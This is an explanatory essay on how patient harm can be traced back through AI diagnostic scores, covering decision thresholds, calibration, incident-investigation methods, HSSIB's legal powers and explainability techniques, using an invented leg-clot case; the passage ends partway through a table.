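# Tracing patient harm back through an AI diagnostic score

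## How a probability score becomes a clinical action

Diagnostic AI tools use a patient's data to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will soon suffer a medical event such as a heart attack. Many express the estimate as a probability, called the patient's score. A clinician, or a rule the hospital set in advance, then turns the score into an action, such as ordering a scan or sending the patient home. If the patient is harmed, hospitals, manufacturers, regulators and courts may attempt a trace, working backwards from the harm, through the action, to the score and the data behind it, but traces often fail.

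In one case where the investigation reached an answer, a patient had a HeartFlow analysis, a computer assessment of the heart's arteries based on a CT scan, on 18 January 2019, and the result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and another CT scan showed that the negative result was wrong. Doctors made an urgent referral for cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not its software. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found the case in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reports of harm from medical devices. The entry's category is "Injury", which they think is inaccurate because the device itself had not caused the injury.

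They are not obviously right. According to NICE, which advises England's health service on which technologies to use, hospitals in the mid-2010s sent scans to HeartFlow's processing centre in the United States, where a company analyst used each scan to build a 3D model of the arteries. The referring clinician received a report within 48 hours. King's College London's *HeartFlow Technical Evaluation*, written for NICE in 2015, adds that software did most of the work, but that the analyst could edit any of it by hand and that these edits could change the result. If one of those analysts made the 2019 error, the hospital had bought the software and the analyst's work together, as one report. Whether the software or the analyst erred matters a good deal to the company, which has to know what to fix, but much less to the patient. The company also made the finding of human error itself, and Babic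 and colleagues point out that regulators and researchers can do little but take such company reports at face value.

HeartFlow estimates fractional flow reserve, the ratio between the maximum blood flow in a narrowed artery and the maximum flow in a normal one. A value of 0.80 means that 80 per cent of the normal maximum flow gets through, not that the patient has an 80 per cent chance of disease. Cardiology guidelines treat a value of 0.80 or less as significant. Like a cut-off on a probability, this turns a number on a continuous scale into a yes or a no. In the King's College London evaluation, when HeartFlow's process ran twice on the same patients, the two values mostly agreed to within −0.06 to 0.08. That is close agreement, but a difference of that size can still move an artery near 0.80 across the cut-off.

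### The links from data to harm

Nine links usually lie between a patient's data and the outcome, and different people control them.

| Link | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Staff examine the patient, take blood and write down symptoms and history | Clinicians and the laboratory |
| Input feed | Software copies those records into the model's input fields | The hospital's IT staff and the supplier of its records system |
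| Model version | One particular release of the model receives the inputs | The developer, and the hospital that decides when to update |
| Score | The model computes a number | The developer, through the model's design |
| Display | A number, a colour or an alert appears on a screen, or fails to | The records supplier and the hospital |
| Decision threshold | A rule compares the score with a fixed value | The hospital, a guideline committee or the developer |
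| Judgement | A clinician weighs the score against everything else | The clinician |
| Action | The patient gets a test or treatment, or goes without | The clinician and the patient, within what the hospital can offer |
| Outcome | The disease takes its course | Nobody fully |

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto builds and runs its own models. The hospital's records often give two times for a vital sign, when someone took the measurement and when the entry reached the system. The paper recommends using the later time when training a model, because a model in live use can work only with data that has already reached the system. An investigator can easily overlook this difference. Suppose a nurse takes a temperature at nine o'clock and enters it at ten, and the model runs at half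 past nine. The chart will later show a fever at nine, even though the model had no temperature when it ran.

The sepsis models of Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, show how much can vary between hospitals that nominally use the same tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic's models rescore every hospital patient every 15 minutes. The first version came out in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. At the four health systems in the study, the second version triggered the alerts, while the first kept calculating scores in the background without triggering any. Each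 system had also tuned the second version to its own past patients. A patient could therefore have two Epic sepsis scores at the same time, only one of which could trigger an alert, and could get a third score at a hospital in another health system.

A missing input can make a score unreliable even when the model version is correct. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour of a patient's stay if no complete blood count has come back, because the scores then vary too much. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30 per cent of the sepsis cases for this reason.

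The next step is display, and clinicians are not always shown a high score. In the two county emergency departments that Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the alert appeared only when the score had reached 6 and a clinician opened the patient's chart. Many hospitals also mute an alert for some hours after a clinician dismisses it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated an eight-hour mute at three hospitals around Boston. Without muting, a patient who was about to develop sepsis had a 62 per cent chance of scoring higher than one who was not. With muting, the figure fell to 53 per cent, barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that an early false alarm suppresses a later, correct one.

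The score a clinician sees may look like a probability without being one. Epic's second version runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues note that the number is not an absolute probability, so a 40 does not mean a 40 per cent chance of sepsis. Babic and colleagues give the example of a diabetes model that reports log odds, a scale statisticians often use. A log odds of −2 is a probability of about 12 per cent, and few clinicians could convert it in their heads. A user can therefore misread a score even when the model works as its developer intended. Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 tools that had reached clinical use or public release. Of the 96 that gave a number, 71 gave a probability and about a quarter gave something else.

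People choose the decision threshold before the patient arrives. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for the second version of its sepsis model and leaves the final figure to each health system. The same threshold can perform differently at different health systems. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

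In Toronto the clinical team picks the threshold from a table showing how many alerts and misses each option would produce. Yan and colleagues give an example for a hypothetical project with 930 cases over ten months, 205 of which ended in the event the model was meant to predict. At a threshold of 0.192, the model produces 494 alerts, catches 154 of the events and misses 51. At 0.586, it produces 72 alerts, catches 39 events and misses 166. A team with too few staff to answer 49 alerts a month might sensibly choose the higher threshold, but it would accept 115 more misses. The team can see the number of misses in the table when it chooses, although nobody can yet say which patients they will be.

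Few developers publish their reasons for choosing a threshold. Many of the tools in the review by Gray and colleagues sorted patients into classes such as low and high risk, but only 35 papers described the rule for doing so. In 17 of those, the threshold was arbitrary. One tool labelled every probability under 0.5 as low risk. An investigator who looks into a threshold years later may find that the developers had no reason for choosing it.

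Some outputs lead directly to an action. For example, a model can reorder the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist without anyone's approval. More often a clinician decides what to do, and regulators expect this. FDA (2025) cleared version 4.0 of the HeartFlow analysis to support clinicians, who were to combine the result with the patient's history, symptoms and other tests and with their own professional judgement. Some clinicians, however, accept a machine's output with too little checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

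### Calibration, sensitivity and predictive value

A probability score describes a group of similar patients but is applied to one of them. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 100 women with a predicted cancer risk of 30 per cent, among whom one would expect to find 30 malignancies. Calibration is the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If 30 of the women do have cancer, the model is well calibrated at that level of risk; if 60 do, its scores there are too low. Testing calibration requires many patients because each woman either has cancer or does not.

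The other common measures can be calculated only after someone has set a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who score at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease who score below it. The positive predictive value is the share of patients at or above the threshold who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of patients below it who do not.

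Deep vein thrombosis is a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and it can kill if part of it breaks off and lodges in the lung. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to the records of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms that suggested a clot. Ultrasound had found one in 1,146 (19 per cent). Each model used the same six facts: age, sex, any previous clot, active cancer, whether another diagnosis was at least as likely, and the result of a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolving clot in the blood.

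At a threshold of 0.02, the simplest model, an ordinary logistic regression, had a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of 31 per cent. It caught roughly 1,120 clots and missed 23. Among people without a clot, about 3,400 scored at or above the threshold and about 1,500 scored below it. The positive predictive value was 25 per cent and the negative predictive value was 98 per cent. These figures probably overstate the model's performance slightly, because the researchers tested it on the same patients they had used to train it.

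The same model would have given different figures at a different threshold. Wynants and colleagues argue that no model has a single sensitivity. In their example, ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, detects 98 per cent of cancers at a threshold of 6 per cent and 76 per cent at a threshold of 50 per cent. A court can therefore learn very little from an expert witness who quotes a sensitivity without its threshold.

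### Where a threshold should come from

The standard rule for setting a threshold is the work of two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it as follows. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of a needed action: how much better a diseased patient fares with the action than without it. Let *H* be the harm of an unneeded action: how much worse a healthy patient fares with it than without it. The action brings the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth taking when

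*p* × *B* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *H*

and, after rearrangement, when

*p* ≥ *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. When a missed disease does much more harm than a needless intervention, *B* is much larger than *H* and the threshold is low.

Wynants and colleagues calculate the threshold for ADNEX from the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. They put this at 95 per cent if doctors miss a cancer and 15 per cent if they find and treat it, so the benefit of treatment, *B*, is 80. For a needless operation on a benign tumour they put it at 5 per cent, so the harm, *H*, is 5. The threshold is then 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 per cent. These figures are estimates, and a hospital with a long waiting list might reasonably set *H* higher, because each needless referral delays someone who does have cancer.

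The same calculation can start from a threshold and give the ratio of *B* to *H*. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.02 as common in practice for leg clots. It implies that *B* is 0.98 / 0.02, or 49, times *H*, so whoever adopts it treats one clot found as worth 49 needless scans, whether or not anybody wrote that down. The threshold is low on purpose, since a missed clot can be fatal and an ultrasound of the leg does little harm. A team that lets a computer pick the threshold with the fewest errors treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly any doctor would defend for a disease like this one.

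The rule requires a calibrated score. If the scores run too low, patients who should be above the threshold fall below it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that *B* and *H* must not depend on *p*. They think doctors often break this condition in thrombosis, where the event that defines the disease may also be the one that treatment is meant to prevent, so the calculation counts it twice. Using *B* and *H* to measure something separate from the clot, such as deaths, avoids this double counting. Patients also differ in how much they mind a needless intervention. Someone who minds it twice as much as the hospital assumed would have a threshold of just under 0.04, compared with the hospital's 0.02.

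When the action is a test rather than a treatment, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and treats according to the result. The figure of 0.02 for leg clots works as a testing threshold because it determines who gets an ultrasound. The simple formula still applies to that choice as long as *B* and *H* cover all the scan's consequences, including missed clots and blood thinners given after a false positive.

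### The clot case

In this invented case, a person with a painful, swollen leg sees a clinician, and a diagnostic model gives a score of 0.012, meaning a 1.2 per cent chance of a clot in the leg. The hospital's threshold for an ultrasound is 0.02. The clinician doesn't order an ultrasound, and the patient goes home. Six days later, doctors find a clot in the patient's lung. The numbers are realistic. One of Yusufujiang and colleagues' models, a neural network, gave a score of 0.012 to a real patient in their data.

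A clot can be missed even when every step works as intended, although to the family it will look like a failure of the model. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 0.012 have a clot in the leg. All 1,000 fall below the threshold, so if their clinicians follow the rule, none gets an ultrasound and about 12 go home with a clot.

The result is justified under the threshold rule. If the harm of one needless scan counts as 1, the benefit of one needed scan is 49. Scanning all 1,000 patients would bring a benefit of 12 × 49, or 588, and a harm of 988, so the scans are not worth doing by the hospital's own valuation. With a threshold of 0.01, the patient would have had the ultrasound, along with everyone else who scored between 0.01 and 0.02, and the hospital would have been treating one found clot as worth 99 needless scans. No threshold above zero removes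 all the misses. Wynants and colleagues call false negatives and false positives unavoidable even for ADNEX, which separates sick from healthy patients unusually well.

A trace that starts from the clot in the lung therefore has three questions to answer.

A clinician at the bedside cannot tell whether the score was wrong. The patient may be one of the 12 in 1,000 whom a sound model leaves unscanned, or the input feed may have dropped a blood result that would have made the score ten times higher.

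To trace harm to a score, we need to know whether it changed the clinician's action. If the clinician had already settled on a pulled muscle and would have sent the patient home without any model, the score made no difference, however wrong it was. HeartFlow found that an analyst's mistake made the result false, but this does not show what the doctors would have done with a correct one.

It is unclear whether the action caused the harm. An ultrasound on the day might have led to treatment that stopped the clot from reaching the lung. It might also have found nothing, because the clot had not yet formed or was in a vein the scan did not cover.

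## The view that investigators should reconstruct the whole system of care

Professional accident investigators would start the clot case with the patient's visit rather than the score, and ask how the tool, the staff and the workplace together led to the patient going home without a scan. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety risks across the country's health service, takes this view in *Building a safer future for patients*, arguing that nobody can understand the risks of AI by examining algorithms in isolation.

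The best argument for the view is that a model's errors are often a poor guide to patients' injuries. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an AI adviser based on a large language model that clinicians used in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, but only 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse event that the researchers attributed to the system.

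An accurate model can also hurt patients. If a threshold catches more disease but sends more people for scans than the department can handle, waiting times grow and some patients may come to harm. An investigator who checked only the model would find nothing wrong with it.

### Macrae's four sets of questions

Carl Macrae, a professor who writes about safety investigation, set out this view at length in *What happens when "AI kills a patient"?* (2026). He wants health services to settle questions about detection, information sharing, explanation and accountability before a serious case occurs.

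Staff already report too few of their problems with technology, and the clot case could easily go unreported. The doctors who find the clot in the lung may work in another hospital and not know that a model scored the leg six days earlier. Unless one of them looks back, nobody reports an AI incident. Macrae therefore wants hospitals to monitor their tools continuously instead of waiting for reports. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes a similar warning from HSSIB, which saw signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were not yet mature.

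Once somebody has noticed, the investigators need six kinds of evidence:

- clinical, such as the care the patient received and its outcome;
- experiential, meaning what patients and staff can tell about what happened;
- management, such as audit logs (automatic records of what a system received, produced and showed) and governance records;
- organisational, such as care pathways and local policies;
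- technical, such as the model's version history and the specification of its training data;
- regulatory, such as validation studies and hazard analyses.

In the clot case, the hospital would hold most of the first four kinds of evidence, and the developer would hold most of the rest. The patient and family alone hold some of the experiential evidence. Macrae expects some holders to be reluctant to share what they have, particularly after a serious event, and wants formal agreements in place beforehand.

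To explain the harm, investigators then have to closely study both the model's technical workings and the setting where people used it, including time pressure, training and staffing. Macrae holds that harmful events never have a single, simple cause, which seems too strong. By HeartFlow's account, one analyst's mistake produced the false negative of 2019. A supporter of the system view would ask why nobody caught the mistake. Answering that question may well do more to prevent the next one, but the mistake still caused the false result.

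Macrae sees accountability largely as settling who has to change what. Clinicians use the tool, managers buy it, regulators check it and manufacturers build it, so blaming only the clinician would leave what the others do unchanged.

### Why investigators need not open the model

Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, a letter replying to Macrae in August, argue that a trace can succeed even if nobody can follow the model's internal computations. Investigators have never had full access to a clinician's mind. They reconstruct what the clinician decided and did from notes, interviews and circumstances, and this work is still considered worthwhile. By the same standard, investigators of harm involving AI need enough evidence to explain how and why it happened, but not a record of every computation in the model.

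The comparison between the model and a clinician holds up well, though the model is easier to study in one respect. A hospital that has kept the inputs and the model version can run the model again to see whether it gives the same score, a check called a replay. Investigators can't replay a clinician's judgment, but they can ask for the reasons behind it. If a clinician says "I thought it was a pulled muscle, because the patient had been running," investigators can ask the patient whether that was so. A score of 0.012 doesn't include any reasons they could check, which is why some people want models to explain their scores.

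Johnston and colleagues think clinical AI may need new duties to log, keep and share evidence, but not a separate response to harm. Macrae would also build on existing safety systems, but wants to add specialised roles and resources for AI. Johnston and colleagues' approach seems better suited to a tool like the one in the clot case, since most of what happens after the score is ordinary hospital work. However, a team with no data specialist might not think to check whether a blood result had reached the model.

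### How a reconstruction proceeds

Johnston and colleagues propose adapting the London Protocol, a method from 2004 for analysing health care incidents. The protocol draws on James Reason, who attributed accidents to conditions that make front-line errors likely and to failures of the defences meant to catch them. Vincent, Adams and colleagues rewrote it in *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (2024) for a health service in which more care happens outside hospitals and over longer periods.

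The review team has at least two members, one who knows the clinical setting but had no direct part in the incident and one who knows how to investigate. The hospital first looks after the patient, the family and the staff. The team then decides how far back to look, collects documents, observes work where the incident happened, and interviews those involved. An individual interview usually takes 20 to 30 minutes. The interviewer first establishes the facts of what happened, then asks what went well and what went wrong, what contributed to each problem, and finally how staff handled the aftermath.

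The team uses this evidence to build a timeline and marks where accounts disagree. It identifies "care management problems", which must be specific, such as "surgeon not informed of patient's latex allergy" rather than "poor communication". The team examines the defences that should have caught each problem, then looks for contributory factors at eight levels: the patient, the individual staff member, the task, the team, the working environment, information systems and technology, the organisation's management, and the wider institutional setting. Earlier versions had seven levels, but Vincent and colleagues moved to eight because devices, digital tools and AI had changed the workplace so much.

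The protocol avoids the term "root cause analysis" because it suggests that an incident has one cause, or very few. It treats finding out what happened as only the first stage, and uses an incident mainly to learn about the wider system. A family that wants to know why the patient got a clot in the lung should receive an explanation from the investigation, but the protocol's main purpose is to make care safer for later patients.

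Graber, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis*, keep the older term and adapt the method to missed diagnoses. Hospitals have usually sent questions about a clinician's judgement to peer review rather than the safety team. Graber and colleagues think this leaves out too much. Problems in the clinician's thinking were involved in 74 per cent of 100 diagnostic errors in one internal medicine series and 92 per cent of 209 emergency department cases in another. Problems in the system also appear in most cases, so a review has to cover both. The review sorts possible causes under four headings: the case itself, the patient and family, the context of care, and the clinician's reasoning. A diagnostic score belongs under both the context of care, as part of the hospital's computer systems, and the clinician's reasoning, which it informs.

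Graber and colleagues want the review to begin immediately, if possible, rather than within the usual 72 hours, because people's recall of an event fades within days. They also put the clinicians involved on the review team. Vincent and colleagues interview those clinicians instead, and would sometimes delay the deeper conversations until distressed staff are ready. When investigators trace harm through a score, there is a strong case for starting quickly, because few records show what a clinician thought on seeing the number. The case for including the clinicians on the team is weaker, because saying "I followed the score" may carry different risks for them than saying "I hardly looked at it."

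Graber and colleagues list eleven sample interview questions, including what the clinician first considered and how certain they felt. None mentions advice from a computer, so an investigator would have to add questions about the score.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin start with the model. They divide the path from a flaw to an injury into five stages and name the people who should answer for each. The middle column applies their stages to the clot case.

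| Stage | In the clot case | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | A blood result drops out of the input feed, or the model's training data included few patients like this one | Developer or data steward; the clinician in charge of the tool |
| AI behaviour | The model gives 0.012 | Developer or model owner; the hospital |
| Human and workflow response | The clinician accepts, questions or ignores the score | The person in charge of the workflow; clinical leaders and human-factors staff |
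| Decision or system effect | Nobody orders an ultrasound, and the patient goes home | The clinical service, operations managers and the quality and safety team |
| Downstream harm | Doctors find a clot in the lung | The hospital's safety or AI governance team; the system's owner; the developer |

Between each stage and the next, somebody could have stopped the problem, and the investigator asks why nobody did. Sebin and Karaman Sebin warn that real events can branch, skip stages or stop halfway. They chose their evidence to illustrate the pathway, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet validated their template in a prospective study, so it is best used as a checklist.

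### The clot case, in order

In the clot case, the doctors find the lung clot on day six, so investigators cannot interview anyone before then. By then, according to Graber and colleagues, the clinician's memory of the visit has already begun to fade. An investigation that combined the three methods might run as follows.

1. Staff treat the patient and tell the family what they know. The safety team asks the hospital's IT department and the developer to preserve everything they hold on the visit.
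2. Investigators interview the clinician that same day. They ask which diagnosis came to mind first and how certain it seemed, when the score appeared on the screen, and what the clinician would have done without it.
3. They talk to the patient, if well enough, and to the family. They ask what the patient told staff about the leg, what staff said about coming back, and when any new symptoms began.
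4. They interview the nurses on that shift and the ultrasound staff. They ask how busy the department was, how long a scan would have taken to arrange, and whether clinicians ever order one for a patient below the threshold.
5. They request the medical record, the staff rota, the hospital's guideline on leg clots and the audit log for the score.
6. They spend time in the clinic and watch how clinicians use the model on an ordinary day.
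7. They interview the managers who bought the model and the committee that set the threshold at 0.02. They ask for minutes, the results of any local tests, and a list of later changes.
8. They ask the developer which model version was running, which inputs it received, what faults the company knew of and how it had validated the model. They ask the regulator about similar reports from elsewhere.

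The London Protocol would put the documents and the clinic visit before most of the interviews. This order follows Graber and colleagues, because the documents will keep for a few days if someone has secured them.

Suppose the ultrasound staff mention in step 4 that their room closes at five, and the record shows that the patient arrived at seven. A scan that evening would have meant sending the patient across the city. Studying the model could not have revealed this problem, which the hospital can act on.

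It is much less clear that the closed room had anything to do with the harm. The score was below 0.02, so a clinician who followed the rule would have sent the patient home at noon as well. A clinician inclined to overrule the score might have ordered a scan at noon but not at seven. The closed room belongs on the list of contributory factors either way. The protocol has no formal test for whether a factor was a necessary cause, meaning that this patient would not have come to harm without it, so the team has to use its judgement.

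The team may also wonder whether anyone made a diagnostic error. Graber and colleagues list four definitions in current use, and they conflict on the clot case. Under one, a diagnosis counts as missed if better information later shows that it was, so the case qualifies if the clot was already in the leg. Under another, an error is a missed opportunity to make the correct diagnosis, and a clinician who followed a sensible threshold may not have had that opportunity. Graber and colleagues advise hospitals not to debate the point at length. This is sensible for a safety team, but a court would still have to consider whether the care was good enough.

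### Whether anyone remains answerable

Critics can object that such a reconstruction traces the harm to so many causes that nobody has to answer for it. The clot case involves a clinician, a committee, an ultrasound department, an IT team and a developer, and each can blame the others.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, show that the method is only part of the difficulty. Many philosophers hold people morally responsible for a decision only if they had control over it and understood it well enough. A clinician meets both conditions for the final decision, but not for how the software reached its advice. Habli and colleagues studied the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis. Some fluid loss never enters the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician at the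 bedside can see already has too much. Clinicians can form their own opinion each time, so that the tool adds little, or they can accept its advice blindly. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved, developers included, fully meets the traditional conditions for responsibility.

Supporters of the system view have several replies. Vincent and colleagues have the hospital use a separate disciplinary procedure if a safety review uncovers behaviour that may deserve blame. For such cases, Graber and colleagues recommend consoling people who made an honest error, coaching those who took risks, and punishing only recklessness. They would judge decisions and actions, not the outcome. Sebin and Karaman Sebin name someone for every stage, and Habli and colleagues would count developers and safety engineers among those morally accountable.

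These replies partly succeed. They establish who has to fix each fault and identify people who acted recklessly, but they leave open who owes the patient compensation, which Vincent and colleagues place outside the scope of the protocol. A family that needs money for long-term care could receive an excellent report and still have to start again in court.

### Getting evidence from the developer

A hospital's own team has no special legal powers over a developer. If the contract does not require the company to hand over the model's version history, the team can only ask for it. The company may refuse because of trade secrets or a possible lawsuit, and step 8 could then produce nothing.

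In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has some of the powers needed for such an investigation. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, its investigators can require "any person" to answer questions or supply documents and equipment. They can also enter premises in England, other than private homes, and copy any document that the equipment there can display, including the developer's records if a hospital's screens can show them. HSSIB asks for voluntary help first. Anyone who then ignores a formal notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, as the law firm Bevan Brittan explains in *Health and Care Act 2022 regulatory changes*.

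The law also gives people a reason to talk to HSSIB. Subject to some exceptions, HSSIB must not disclose its investigation material, a protection known as the "safe space". Disclosure requires the chief investigator's consent or a High Court order, according to *Reviewing our new powers and how they will impact you* (Weaver, 2022). HSSIB's final reports must not assess blame or civil or criminal liability. A developer may therefore be franker with HSSIB than with a hospital it could face in a lawsuit. The protection also generally keeps the material from the patient's family.

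Geography also limits these powers. HSSIB's investigators could not have entered HeartFlow's processing centre in the United States. They could have sent the company a notice, but enforcing it abroad would probably have been difficult. HSSIB also looks for cases with lessons for the wider health service, so it would most likely leave a single missed clot for the hospital to investigate.

HSSIB came close to abolition. In 2025 a government review recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which regulates and inspects care in England, take over its functions, and ministers put the change into the Health Bill. Patient safety managers feared that staff would speak less openly to an organisation that also regulates care. Macrae raised similar concerns. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, as the organisation Patient Safety Learning (2026) reported in a news item. The Department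 of Health and Social Care (2026) updated its *Health Bill* fact sheet on 22 October, and its proposals now preserve HSSIB's current legal status. The bill was still before the House of Lords four days later, when the Health Foundation published its *Briefing* (2026).

### Who can do the work

Few hospitals have people who can carry out all eight steps well. *Systems analysis of clinical incidents* (Vincent, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research since 1990 on methods of incident analysis and found only 20 studies that met its criteria. Fifteen of these mostly described what an investigation had found, with little or no criticism of the method. Five examined the analysis process itself, and none ran an experiment or compared methods directly. Users found root cause analysis simple but poor at revealing wider influences. The richer methods, including the London Protocol, revealed more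 but required training in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other.

Everyday investigations are probably worse than those in published studies. Many commentators think that hospital analyses are often poor, and Vincent and colleagues partly blame pressure to produce many compulsory reports quickly. When a diagnostic model is involved, the team also needs skills in statistics and software. Researchers do not know how far investigators agree with one another, so two competent teams might give different accounts of the clot case, and nobody could say which was better.

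The usual reply is that investigators should examine fewer incidents more thoroughly. Vincent and colleagues recommend a small number of deep reviews, along with studies of themes common to many similar incidents. A hospital could review 20 missed clots together, with a statistician and a software specialist on the team, at far less cost than 20 full investigations. This uses scarce skills sensibly, but the family in the clot case would get a deep review only if the hospital selected their case.

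HSSIB is now trying the approach on AI. In August 2026 it began investigating *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, which covers software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. The investigators will examine how the software has contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable for its safety. *AI scribes in the NHS*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives summer 2027 as the expected date for the findings. The investigation will test only part of what the clot case requires, because a clinician can compare the notes with what the patient said but has no such check for a score of 0.012.

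## The view that the model must explain the score it gave

Some clinicians, lawyers and computer scientists think a diagnostic model should give reasons with every score, so that a clinician can challenge the score at the bedside and an investigator can assess it months later. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 staff at one hospital trust in the English West Midlands. Clinicians there found it hard to trust models that gave no clear rationale, especially in rare or complex cases.

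Medical software could once explain its answers. In the early 1970s, the physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN, a program that applied written rules to give advice on antibiotics. *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, reports that a user could ask MYCIN "Why?" and the program would backtrack through its calculations to show how it had reached its answer. A doctor who thought one of the rules was wrong could point to it.

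Most current models have no explicit rules to retrace. A neural network combines its inputs using thousands or millions of numerical weights learned in training. Anyone with access to the model can list every calculation, but the list may be too long and complex for a person to understand, as Blackman and Veerapen (2025) note in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. A usable explanation has to be much shorter, so it leaves things out, and it can be wrong.

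### Berz's two kinds of transparency

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Berz works out what English negligence law should require. Berz separates "pre-deployment transparency" from "post-deployment interpretability". Pre-deployment transparency is what a hospital and its clinicians need to know before they adopt a tool, such as its intended use, the origin of its training data and the limits of its performance. Post-deployment interpretability means that the clinician must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made each recommendation for a patient, but need not understand how the whole algorithm works.

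Berz describes a screen that shows only "malignancy risk: 0.72". A better screen would add the features that drove the estimate, such as the lesion's size and growth rate, along with a margin of uncertainty and a warning if the patient was unlike those in the training data. The doctor could then consider whether the estimate fits the patient.

The legal argument starts from the doctor's duty to act reasonably. English courts generally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports, if it has a logical basis. Berz argues that a tool's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it, because the doctor must be able to justify the decision for the individual patient. Berz writes, "A recommendation that cannot be interrogated cannot readily ground a duty of compliance." The same reasoning can count against a doctor who does follow the tool. The doctor may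 be liable for ordering no further tests when a heat map highlights a part of the scan that does not fit the suspected disease. Berz also thinks courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep the relevant records.

This view depends on explanations that accurately reflect how the model produced its score. Berz names several existing methods that could provide them, including SHAP, LIME and heat maps, but does not test whether they do.

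### How the methods produce an explanation

Attribution divides a score among the inputs that raised or lowered it. The best-known approach uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is the usual software for calculating them. Suppose a model has *n* inputs. Let *S* be any set of inputs that does not include input *j*, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have the patient's values and the rest have the values of a reference group. The contribution of input *j* is then

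φ<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and the sum runs over every possible *S*. The difference *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) is the change in output when input *j* joins *S*. The factorials weight these changes so that φ<sub>*j*</sub> is the average change over every possible order of adding the inputs. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes. A computer can quickly work through the 64 sets that six inputs form, but a hundred inputs form more than 10<sup>30</sup>, so for many kinds of model the software estimates the values from a sample.

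LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model's behaviour only for inputs close to the patient's.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a colour overlay marking the regions of the scan that most influenced the output. A common method, Grad-CAM, calculates the map from the late layers of a neural network.

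A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction, for example "with a positive blood test, this patient would have been above the threshold". Investigators can check this by making the change and rerunning the model. Large language models can also generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which are the easiest kind to read.

### The clot case, input by input

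Suppose the model in the clot case is a logistic regression that uses the six facts in Yusufujiang and colleagues' models. It adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The coefficients here are invented.

| | Log odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patient | −1.45 | 19 per cent |
| With the negative D-dimer (−1.37) | −2.82 | 5.6 per cent |
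| With the other five inputs as well (−1.59) | −4.41 | 1.2 per cent |

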